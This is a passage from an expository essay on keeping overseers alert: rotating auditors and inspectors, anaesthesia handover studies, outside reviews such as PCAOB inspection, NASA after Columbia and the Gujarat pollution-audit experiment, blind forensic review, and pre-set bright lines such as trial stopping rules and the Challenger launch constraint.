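Unlike company auditors, restaurant inspectors and FDA investigators don't work for the businesses they visit. The restaurant and device results are therefore especially relevant to the familiarity threat, because performance seemed to get worse with familiarity even without a client's fees to protect. Nuclear operators and national banks do pay fees to their regulators, but they can't replace an inspector they dislike. Factory auditing is closer to company auditing, and there who paid had about twice as large an effect as having a returning auditor. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, discussed later under outside review, tested a change in how auditors were paid and assigned.

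Some violations are also easier to see than others. A newcomer can recognise a blocked fire exit on the first day by comparing it with the safety code. The auditors at Waste Management needed to know how long trucks actually lasted and how the company had changed its estimates over the years. Fresh attention is less useful when the evidence of drift lies in old files that the newcomer hasn't read.

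The time needed to learn a site may matter most. An inspector can see most of a restaurant in one visit, but learning a nuclear plant or a large company can take a year or more. In Florida, the newcomer's advantage appeared on the first visit, which is when a new company auditor or resident nuclear inspector knows least. Changing inspectors every year could therefore improve restaurant inspections but be a mistake at a power plant or a multinational company.

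## Handing over and choosing how long a term should last

A new overseer makes mistakes and does extra work because they don't yet know the client, site or system. This handover loss is small at a restaurant and can be large at a power plant. How often to change overseers depends on the size of that loss and on how quickly an overseer who stays becomes less alert.

### What the file leaves out

An overseer's file records what they tested and concluded, but seldom what they learned along the way, such as which manager gives straight answers, which explanations later turned out to be wrong, or how much the monthly figures normally vary. Some of this is awkward to write down. An auditor who suspects that a finance director lacks the skills for the job may not want to say so in a document that lawyers could one day read.

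Anaesthetists have similar knowledge. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) argue in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* that an anaesthetist has to know the patient's condition, understand what the surgeons are doing and anticipate what will happen next. A chart shows the incoming anaesthetist the last hour's blood pressure, but not what the outgoing anaesthetist expected in the next hour.

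Without this knowledge, the new overseer may miss errors, take longer or rely more on what the client says. That reliance is the hardest of the three to spot. A newcomer who doesn't understand an unusual transaction has to ask about it, and the managers who arranged it usually know the most. For the first year or two, a new auditor can therefore depend on managers more than the old one did, even with no friendship or past approvals to protect. One warning sign is a file in which managers' explanations are the only support for unusual items.

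The loss seems to grow with the number of people who leave. Gipper and colleagues found that audits took more hours when only the lead partner changed, but they found no clear drop in quality. When a company changed its whole audit firm, the hours rose further, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find deficiencies in the first year. That fits the Dutch survey, in which most respondents expected more deficiencies in a new auditor's first year. But the American companies mostly chose to change firms, and some may have done so because their accounts already had problems.

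### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

Surgery is the best-measured case of replacing the person keeping watch partway through a job. Anaesthetists often replace one another during long operations, and researchers can see within weeks how the patients fared. Studies of these handovers test what happens when a newcomer takes over unfinished work, but they can't show the effects of years of familiarity, because the first anaesthetist has been watching for only a few hours.

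Cooper and colleagues (1982) collected more than 1,000 accounts of errors and failures during anaesthesia. *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* (Agarwala and Lane-Fall, 2017) reports that 96 of them involved one anaesthetist relieving another. In 28 cases the relief anaesthetist discovered an error or some other lapse in care, and in 10 the changeover helped cause the problem. A newcomer might notice that the vaporiser, which supplies anaesthetic gas, is empty, or that the patient's blood pressure has been falling slowly. The falling blood pressure is a small example of drift, and someone who reads the whole chart on arrival may see it at once.

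The count of 28 to 10 doesn't prove that relief does more good than harm. The accounts came from anaesthetists, who would remember a dramatic discovery more easily than an error nobody noticed. Agarwala and Lane-Fall also class these cases as short breaks, with the first anaesthetist due to return. Cooper later concluded that relief was probably better than none, but that "relief that is not conducted safely is probably worse than no relief". According to AHRQ PSNet's *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, a commentary on one case that went badly, poor handovers can lead to errors such as a wrong drug or dose.

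Jones and colleagues (2018) found more harm after handovers between anaesthetists in a study of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada. In 5,941 of the operations, one anaesthetist handed over to another and did not return. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of patients who kept the same anaesthetist. After adjusting for differences between the patients and operations, the researchers estimated one extra bad outcome for every 15 handovers, or about 7 percentage points, according to IHPI (2018), a health policy institute at the University of Michigan.

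The HandiCAP trial (2022) was the first to assign handovers at random. It covered patients at 12 German centres who had serious existing illness and were due for major surgery lasting at least two hours. The researchers assigned 908 patients to a complete handover and 909 to none. ESAIC, the European anaesthesiology society, reported that 30% of the handover group died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of the other group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

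Zou and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.89 for the trial, with a margin of error from 0.72 to 1.10. Given the 33% starting rate, handovers could have had any effect from preventing bad outcomes in about 7 patients per 100 to causing them in about 2. Handovers may therefore have done modest harm to the trial's patients, but probably not as much as the Ontario estimate.

### Why the trial and the records disagree

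The most likely reason is that longer operations are both more dangerous and more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* cites earlier research linking length to both handovers and complications. In Ontario, the median operation with a handover lasted 275 minutes, compared with 180 minutes for those without one, and a larger share of the operations with a handover were urgent.

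Jones and colleagues adjusted for length and urgency, but hospital records may not show whether a six-hour operation was planned to take that long or ran over because the patient kept bleeding. Random assignment avoids this problem by spreading difficult cases evenly between the groups.

Records from the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, show how much these differences can matter. In *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, Saager and colleagues (2014) found that 8.8% of patients with no change of anaesthetist died or had a major complication in hospital, compared with 11.6% after one change and 21.2% after four or more. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' health and the type and length of surgery, each change was associated with only 8% higher odds. From a starting rate of 8.8%, that is an increase of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 before adjustment.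 Because adjusting for measured differences removed most of the apparent harm, unmeasured differences may explain some of the rest.

Handovers in the trial may also have been safer than usual. Its lead investigator acknowledged in a talk for Rethinking Clinical Trials that it left out nights and weekends, when tired staff might hand over badly. The investigators told the anaesthetists what information to pass on, though not how. In Germany, a senior anaesthetist also supervises three or four operating rooms, so someone who knew the patient could still be available after the doctor in the room had changed. These supervisors knew which patients were due for a handover and may have watched them more closely. In Canada, one physician typically looks after one patient directly.

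Zou and colleagues combined the trial with 13 studies of hospital records. From the eight that measured deaths and complications together, they estimated that handovers raised the risk by 44%. But the adjusted results of seven of those eight range from about an 11% lower risk to a 23% higher one, and averaging such figures cannot give a result near 44%. The combined estimate therefore probably partly reflects differences between patients that the original researchers had already adjusted for. Zou and colleagues also urge caution about whether handovers caused the harm.

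The studies suggest that a planned daytime handover with a supervisor nearby does patients little harm. They do not show how dangerous a hurried handover is at night, when the departing doctor may be the only one who knows the patient.

A short break may bring some of the benefit of a newcomer without losing what the incumbent knows. Agarwala and Lane-Fall describe a study of more than 140,000 operations at an American hospital, in which complete handovers were not linked to harm and short breaks were linked to 6.7% fewer bad outcomes. Staffing may explain the difference, since a department that can spare someone to cover breaks may also have more people to help in a crisis. Still, other organisations could copy the arrangement cheaply by having a colleague cover an overseer's site for a few weeks and write down anything that looks odd.

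### How to hand over

Bagian and Paull, in an editorial on the Ontario study that IHPI quoted, argued that hospitals should treat a handover as a chance to correct errors, almost "an embedded independent consult". The newcomer then has to question what they hear instead of just receiving it. For an overseer with a term of several years, a handover along these lines could go as follows:

1. The organisation names the successor several months before the change, so that the two overseers overlap.
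2. The successor reads the original standard and the main records, and writes down any concerns before hearing the predecessor's opinion.
3. The predecessor writes a list of open questions, including explanations they accepted without proof and checks they never had time to make.
4. The two meet to go through both lists. The successor repeats the main points back, so that either can correct a misunderstanding.
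5. The successor shadows the predecessor on some visits and meetings, then takes charge on a fixed date. The predecessor stays available for questions but has no say in the conclusions.

Several of these steps are already common where mistakes are dangerous. Agarwala and Lane-Fall cite a 2004 study by Patterson and colleagues, who watched handovers at space shuttle mission control, nuclear power plants, and railway and ambulance dispatch centres. Incoming staff commonly read the data beforehand and asked questions face to face. Everyone knew exactly when responsibility changed hands, and staff delayed the handover if something critical was happening.

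Structured handovers seem to help in hospitals. Preventable harm to patients fell by about a quarter after several hospitals gave trainee paediatricians a full handover programme. In other hospitals, checklists helped staff pass on more information, but few of the studies had a proper control group, and very little evidence linked better communication to healthier patients. Agarwala and Lane-Fall add that a checklist is not enough, because staff also need uninterrupted time and a clear idea of who should take part. They knew of no study comparing one structured method with another, so the order and number of steps are largely a matter of judgment.

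Large audit firms appear to rely on shadowing for their biggest clients. Gipper and colleagues heard that planning can start up to two years before the new lead partner takes over. At larger clients, partners' total hours rose before the change, and the successor needed no clear increase in hours in their first year. At smaller clients there was no sign of shadowing, and the new partner worked longer hours after taking over. Shadowing therefore seems to move some of the learning to an earlier year, when someone who knows the client is still there to catch mistakes. The successor's experience also mattered, as recently promoted partners were the only ones who clearly needed extra hours in their first year.

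An organisation can also stagger its changes so that the whole team never leaves at once. If a team of four serves four-year terms and one person leaves each year, three of the four always have at least a year's experience of the client. But the people who stay also preserve the old way of looking at the client, so staggering may reduce the benefit of fresh eyes as well as the loss of knowledge. Gipper and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls the year after the lead and review partners left together.

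### How a predecessor can pass on a blind spot

An outgoing auditor might tell their successor that one subsidiary's profits always look odd but are fine. This saves the successor weeks of work if it is right, but otherwise they have accepted a mistake before looking at the accounts. They can't easily tell whether the advice is right, and it comes from the person who knows the client best. At Waste Management, the senior manager who stayed on could explain to the new engagement partner why earlier teams had accepted the company's accounting.

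Long shadowing increases this danger. A successor who sits beside the old overseer for two years hears the managers' explanations and watches a respected colleague accept them. If they then lead the audit for five years, they will have known the client for seven by the time they leave. A rule that limits tenure should therefore count shadowing toward the limit or keep the shadowing period short.

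This is why the successor in the list above writes down their concerns before the briefing. Once they have heard that the odd profits are fine, they can't see them for the first time again. The predecessor can also help by handing over evidence instead of verdicts. A newcomer can check "The company extended the life of its trucks in 1989, and these are the repair records", but not "we're comfortable with depreciation". The successor should then choose a few matters that the predecessor considers settled and test them again from the original documents.

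These precautions follow from how the problem arises, and the handover studies didn't test them. Hospital researchers mostly counted how much correct information got through, so a handover that passed on every fact along with one mistaken opinion would have scored well.

### An invented example of the best term

This example, with invented numbers, shows how handover loss and familiarity together determine the best length of term. Suppose a new overseer's inexperience adds 6 percentage points to the risk of missing a serious problem in the first year, and this halves each year as they learn, to 3 points in the second year and 1.5 in the third. Suppose also that familiarity adds nothing to the risk in the first year, and that its effect grows by half a point each year after that.

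Over a term of T years, the newcomer's ignorance adds up to 12(1 − 2^−T) points and familiarity adds up to 0.25T(T − 1). The average extra risk per year is therefore:

[12(1 − 2^−T) + 0.25T(T − 1)] / T

The average is lowest, at 3.2 points, when the term lasts seven years. Keeping the overseer as long as the next year's extra risk is below the average for the term so far gives the same answer. After six years the average is 3.2 points and the seventh year would add 3.1, so the overseer should stay. The eighth year would add 3.5, so the overseer should leave after the seventh.

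The table gives the average extra risk per year, in percentage points, under this assumption and three others:

| Length of term | Original numbers | Good handover halves the first loss | Familiarity adds 0.1 a year | Familiarity adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 years | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 years | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 7 years | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
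| 10 years | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 15 years | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

If a good handover halves the newcomer's loss, the best term falls to four years, with five almost as good. The term gets shorter because each change does less harm, so the organisation can change overseers more often. If familiarity adds only 0.1 points a year, the best term rises to about fifteen years. If it adds nothing, rotation is never worthwhile, because each change brings a new loss and prevents none.

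With the original numbers, choosing between five and seven years changes the average by only about 0.1 points, while a good handover lowers it by a whole point. An organisation in this position would do better to work on the handover than to argue over the exact limit.

The example leaves out some effects. A newcomer may uncover old errors, which is a reason to change overseers more often. If each newcomer's discoveries gave a one-off saving of 2 points, the best term would fall from seven years to six, with the other numbers unchanged. An overseer who expects a successor to check their work may also be more careful throughout the term. Finally, a hundred small misses and one disaster can produce the same average, although an organisation might accept more small errors to avoid another failure like Waste Management.

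### Which of these numbers the evidence supplies

None of the numbers is known precisely. The speed of learning is perhaps the best known, though the evidence for it is largely opinion. Halving the loss each year roughly fits the GAO's figures for learning time, which are at least two to three years for a new auditor and one to two for a nuclear inspector.

The initial loss depends on who leaves and what they were watching. In the invented example, the extra risk falls by almost a point a year over the first five years as the newcomer learns. Gipper and colleagues saw no such fall in the serious findings from large American audit firms' own inspections. Changing one partner in such a firm therefore probably adds much less than 6 points of risk, perhaps because the rest of the team stays and works longer hours. Changing the whole firm may add more.

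The best term length depends heavily on the effect of familiarity, which is the least certain number. Gipper and colleagues' imprecise estimate of the yearly rise in serious findings combines the newcomer's learning with any growing familiarity, so it doesn't measure either one separately. Even read generously, the estimate is compatible with familiarity adding half a point a year, a tenth of a point or nothing. In the example, those values would mean changing overseers after seven years, after fifteen or never. The American data also stop at five years.

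The best term differs for other kinds of oversight. It could be a single visit for a restaurant inspector, but it must be longer for a nuclear inspector, who has far more to learn.

An organisation can get better numbers from its own files. It could take a random sample from each year of its overseers' terms, have a skilled outsider redo the checks without knowing how long each overseer had served, and count what the overseers missed. If misses are concentrated in the first year, the organisation needs better handovers, and if they increase towards the end of the term, it needs shorter terms.

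## Commissioning an outside review

An outside review brings in a newcomer while keeping the existing overseer, so the organisation doesn't lose what that overseer knows. The newcomer has to learn enough about the work to criticise it, often in a few days. The review's value also depends on its terms, which the people under review often have a say in.

### Six decisions about the reviewer

Whoever commissions a review has to decide who picks the reviewer and who pays. Managers who choose their own reviewer can pick someone lenient, and a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to please whoever pays. If the theory of moral seduction is right, the reviewer may not notice that the fee is influencing their judgment.

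A reviewer who sees only a summary can check its reasoning but not what it left out, which the original records may show. Showing the reviewer the overseer's conclusion first saves time but makes it easier for them to agree with it.

Someone then has to receive the report and may have to act on it. If it goes only to the person it criticises, it can easily go no further. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same problem. Unless reviewers have a veto, they have to persuade someone else to stop a bad decision.

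Three established forms of review settle these matters differently:

| Decision | Second audit partner | PCAOB inspection | NASA's independent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | The audit firm | The regulator | NASA headquarters |
| Who pays | The audit firm | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | NASA headquarters |
| What the reviewer sees | The team's files and explanations | The files of selected audits | Engineering data and test results |
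| Whether they know the first conclusion | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Who gets the report | The audit firm | The audit firm, and partly the public | Programme managers and NASA's leaders |
| Whether anyone must act | The firm can't issue its opinion without approval | The firm must respond to the deficiencies | Managers need consent to waive a requirement, but NASA's head can overrule a refusal |

### The second partner

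An American audit firm can't release its opinion on a public company until a second partner approves it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, this engagement quality reviewer must know enough to lead the audit and must be independent of the client. The reviewer can come from another firm. Except at very small firms, nobody who led either of the company's previous two audits can serve as reviewer.

The reviewer questions the team and reads its files on the hardest judgments, including why it let the company leave some errors uncorrected. The reviewer may approve the opinion only if, after a careful review, they know of no significant deficiency, such as missing evidence or a wrong conclusion. This lets the reviewer block an opinion, but Andersen's second partner also had to agree to each opinion on Waste Management and agreed every time.

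A reviewer who works from the team's files may not learn what the team failed to examine. If the team never visited a subsidiary with invented sales, the team's files on that subsidiary may still look tidy. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has a standard under which the reviewer isn't expected to judge whether the entire audit followed the rules.

Researchers know little about how many errors second partners catch, because audit firms rarely disclose anything about these reviews. South Korea, however, has made firms publish the reviewer's hours since 2014, according to *Investor response to engagement quality review hours* (2024). *CEO Turnover and the Engagement Quality Reviewer's Audit Effort* used Korean data and found that reviewers spent longer on companies that had changed their chief executive, which the researchers treated as a sign of risk. Reviewers therefore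 seem to put more work into riskier audits, but their hours don't show whether they caught any errors.

Gipper and colleagues found more restatement announcements after lead and review partners left together, which may mean that second partners sometimes accept old mistakes.

### Inspecting finished audits

PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to examine and read the files after the audit firm has issued its opinion. The client can't replace them, and the audit firm doesn't pay them directly. Their findings come too late for investors who have already relied on the accounts, which means much of the benefit has to come from making auditors more careful in later audits.

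Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that barred its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' internal controls and issued more going-concern warnings, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, and going-concern warnings are a doubtful measure of quality, but all three results are consistent with better audits where inspection was possible.

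Inspection works badly if the firm knows which files the inspectors will read. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG helped it get confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and staff then improved the files. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix them, but companies choosing an auditor don't know about them during that year. The PCAOB (2024) has also adopted rules that widen a firm's duty to respond when it learns of deficiencies in a finished audit.

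### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had gradually come to accept the foam loss.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the programmes they were meant to check. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA created such an authority and also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which brings together specialists from NASA, industry and universities to run their own tests on difficult problems.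 Managers can reject the centre's advice.

Neither arrangement could guarantee a good decision. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a part of the fuel tank that NASA had examined and decided to keep, but it missed the shuttle. The following year, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching Discovery before engineers had redesigned more of the foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. The two officials had not taken the matter further because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

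The new system brought the objection to the top of the agency, where the person deciding also had to worry about the schedule. Its effect on safety is hard to judge from the flight record. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, Challenger in 1986, after managers had repeatedly waived a launch limit, and later Columbia. It lost none in the next 22. Even if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that independent review was the cause.

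### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its more polluting factories have had to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that everyone involved told them the audit reports were unreliable, even though the safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could lose its licence for false reports, and it could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

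The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to stay under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover a typical audit, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
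- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The gap was widest for particles in chimney gases, where the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit and the colleges found 59%. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants just below the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks. If factories had really been cutting their pollution just enough to meet the limit, the colleges would have found as many plants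 just below it.

Under the new terms, the gap between the audits and the rechecks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were less likely to report a plant as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall in water pollution. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants under the old system reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained above the limit. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in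 more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new system. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors.

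Gujarat's old system used outside auditors and made factories change them every three years, but it still produced false reports. Each new audit firm needed the factory's money as much as the last one had. An outsider whom the inspected party picks and pays may be no more reliable than an insider, and an insider with different incentives may do better. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit-rating agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the staff who handled the rating business.

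### When the reviewer knows the first answer

A reviewer with no financial ties to the client can still fail to give an independent opinion. Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner check whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun, but in many laboratories the second examiner already knows what the first one decided.

A European field study published in 2020, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, compared blind and non-blind review on real cases. Second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the conclusions about the strength of the evidence when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion, and with 12.5% when they did, according to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services. Higher-status examiners were also more likely to have their conclusion reported as final.

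Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call this the only empirical study of such checks in firearms work. They point out that nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so some of the extra disagreement may have come from second examiners who were wrong. The study therefore shows that knowing the first examiner's answer discourages disagreement, but not that blind review is more accurate.

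In a Rhode Island case that came to light in 2024, three examiners agreed on an impossible match between marks from different types of gun. An outside expert found the mistake. Scientific American reported that non-blind checking, in which reviewers know the earlier conclusion, had made the problem worse. The later examiners may have been looking for reasons to agree with the first, so their agreement may have looked more independent than it was.

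Fingerprint research gives a better idea of what a blind check can catch, because the researchers knew which prints matched. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. The researchers estimated that a second examiner working blind would contradict 81% of these mistakes and repeat the other 19%. If the two examiners' mistakes were independent, the second would have repeated only about 9%. Reviewers with similar training are therefore less independent than they seem, even when they work blind.

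When the same examiners saw the prints again months later, they did not repeat 70% of their earlier mistakes. A small organisation that can't afford a second expert could get some of the benefit by asking its overseer to redo an old check without looking at the first answer. This should catch slips better than mistaken beliefs, which the overseer would probably still hold.

Extra information can also bias a reviewer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A reviewer needs to see the evidence but doesn't need to know what other people believe about it.

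A company audit is too large for a second partner to repeat blind. But the audit firm could pick a few difficult judgments, such as how long the client's trucks will last, and give the partner the underlying records. The partner would write down an estimate before seeing the audit team's.

### "Fresh eyes" on the maternity ward

British maternity wards use the term "fresh eyes" for a regular second look at a baby's heart trace during labour. A cardiotocograph (CTG) records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, and some changes in the trace can mean the baby is short of oxygen. A midwife who has watched the same trace for hours might grow used to a slow deterioration.

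NICE's *Fetal monitoring in labour* (2022), a guideline from the body that advises the health service in England, recommends a full assessment every hour. For women on continuous CTG monitoring, it also recommends that another clinician review each assessment in person before the next one is due.

This recommendation has little research behind it. NICE's *Update information* (2022) records that the only evidence NICE reviewed for the new guideline concerned fetal blood sampling, a different test. NICE's *Rationale and impact* gives the committee's reasons for many of its other recommendations but not for this one. *'Fresh Eyes' in maternity care* (Hyslop-Peart, 2026) notes that there is no national guidance on who may do the review, what makes it objective or what to do when two clinicians disagree. Hyslop-Peart, a midwife who specialises in fetal monitoring, is surveying staff and mothers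 across the UK about how the checks work. The survey should show how much practice varies, but finding out whether the checks make births safer would take a different kind of study.

A second reader could help. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* notes that clinicians read the same trace differently, and that one clinician may read it differently at different times. But a second reader could raise a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary caesarean. A reviewer checking a colleague's assessment will also usually know the first answer, and the firearms study suggests that this makes them less likely to object.

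The way staff arrange the checks may weaken them too. An NHS Scotland procedure, *Newly Qualified Midwife (NQM)/Early Career Midwife (ECM) Support for CTG Reviews*, makes new midwives responsible for finding a reviewer, normally a senior midwife, every hour. It suggests a designated "buddy" to make sure the reviews happen. A buddy is sensible on a busy ward, but one who returns every hour soon knows the trace almost as well as the midwife does. The office of New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner recommended an audit of how often staff asked for a fresh-eyes review after it investigated one midwife's care.

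Hourly reviews can also become a rolling comparison if each reviewer checks only what has changed in the past hour instead of looking at the whole trace from the start of labour.

### Review or rotation

An organisation that commissions an outside review pays for the reviewer's time but avoids the losses of a handover, and it can limit the cost by checking only a sample. In Gujarat, rechecking one reading in five was enough to make cheating risky. An auditor who submitted ten false readings, each with a one in five chance of being rechecked, had an 89% chance of at least one being discovered.

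Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution-control equipment, and brought benefits worth about $7,300. They called these figures tentative because they had to make strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

A pollution reading is unusually easy to recheck. A technician can measure chimney gases without knowing the factory's history, but an outside reviewer who spends a week on a multinational company's accounts has to rely on the existing auditors to explain them. For audits that take a long time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year at a time. The company would still not choose its auditor, and the auditor would have time to understand the company.

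An outside review is a better choice than replacing the overseer when the site is complicated, the overseer is competent, and someone other than the people under review can choose and pay the reviewer. It helps less when the overseer already knows about the drift and has a reason to hide it, because the reviewer may see only what the overseer chose to put in the file. A new overseer has more time to find what is missing. Reviewers who return every year also become familiar with the work, which is why American audit firms have to rotate the partner who reviews an audit as well as the one who leads it.

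## Setting bright lines in advance

A new auditor or an outside reviewer still has to decide whether things have become bad enough to object. If someone has made that decision beforehand by setting a bright line, the overseer only has to check whether anyone has crossed it.

Suppose a hospital ward has 20 nurses and loses one a year. Each year the manager can truthfully say that the ward coped with last year's number and can probably cope with one fewer. But if the hospital decided at the outset to close beds once the ward had fewer than 16 nurses, nobody has to argue about whether losing one more nurse matters. The manager can still ask to keep the beds open, but it will be clear that this is an exception to the rule.

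A bright line limits how far drift can go, but drift can continue up to the line. If a manager has 20 nurses and a minimum of 16, the limit doesn't prevent the first four losses, and the manager may come to treat 16 as the right number instead of the minimum.

### The parts of a usable line

"We will stop if the risk becomes unacceptable" isn't a bright line, because people who want to continue can usually persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable. A usable line has five parts:

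- **A measurable quantity.** People who disagree about the policy should still get the same answer when they measure it.
- **A number.** "Too few nurses" invites an argument, while "fewer than 16" doesn't.
- **A date or timetable.** Otherwise the people bound by the line can put off measuring when they are close to it.
- **A stated consequence.** Andersen's 8% rule required only a consultation, so the partners consulted and approved Waste Management's accounts.
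- **Someone else who can change it.** People who can move their own limit will be most tempted to do so just as they reach it.

### When to stop a clinical trial

Clinical trials have some of the most carefully designed bright lines. Researchers comparing two treatments want to check the results as they come in, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients the worse one. But each check makes it more likely that they will mistake luck for a real difference.

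Researchers usually count a difference between two treatments as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard error measures how much a result tends to vary by chance. If the treatments are equally good, a single test will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If researchers apply the same test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the false alarm rate for the whole trial rises to about 14%, even though each look meets the usual standard. The rate is less than five times as high because each look reuses the earlier data.

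The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed stricter limits in 1979, which keep the overall rate at 5%:

| Look | Share of the data collected | Limit, in standard errors | Chance of passing it by luck at that look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), so the running total of the difference between the treatments has to reach the same size at every look. An early total from a few patients rarely reaches it. The last limit is only slightly above 1.96, so researchers give up little for the chance to stop early.

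A clinical trial's protocol sets the outcome to be measured, the limits for stopping early and the timing of interim reviews before the first patient joins. An outside committee reviews the interim results, which the researchers and the drug's maker usually don't see. In 2002 such a committee recommended ending a large American trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early, after breast cancer cases passed a limit set in advance.

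These committees also use judgment, for instance about unforeseen side effects, and they usually advise the trial's sponsor rather than give orders. In practice, anyone who wants to continue after the line is crossed has to explain why.

### Leases that stopped just short

When a limit is a clear number, people also know exactly how far they can go. Under US accounting rules issued in 1976, a company had to treat a lease much like a purchase if the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value. The company then had to record the asset and the debt on its balance sheet. Otherwise, it could usually leave both off.

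An airline that leased an aircraft with a 20-year life for 15 years had to report the lease as a debt. If it shortened the lease by a month and kept the payments to 89% of the aircraft's value, it could avoid reporting the debt, though it owed nearly as much. Companies wrote leases to fall just under the limits on length and payments. In 2005 SEC staff estimated that American companies had about $1.25 trillion of future lease payments that didn't appear on their balance sheets, though many of those leases were short for ordinary business reasons.

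Few companies broke the rule, but it no longer separated renting from borrowing. Moving the limits to 70% and 85% would have led companies to write leases at 69% and 84%. Instead, the accounting standard-setters made public companies put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet from 2019, which removed most of the reward for staying under the limits.

An overseer can look for this kind of avoidance by checking how many results fall just inside a limit, as they did in the false pollution reports in Gujarat. Avoidance is most likely when the people bound by the limit control the quantity being measured and gain a lot from a tiny change in it.

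### The booster joints on Challenger

NASA's limit on space shuttle launches failed because the person it bound could waive it. Rubber rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. In 1985, after hot gas got past the main seal in one joint and damaged the backup, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which meant that the shuttle shouldn't fly until someone had resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. In January 1986 a booster joint leaked on Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the senior managers who approved launches hadn't known about the constraint or the waivers.

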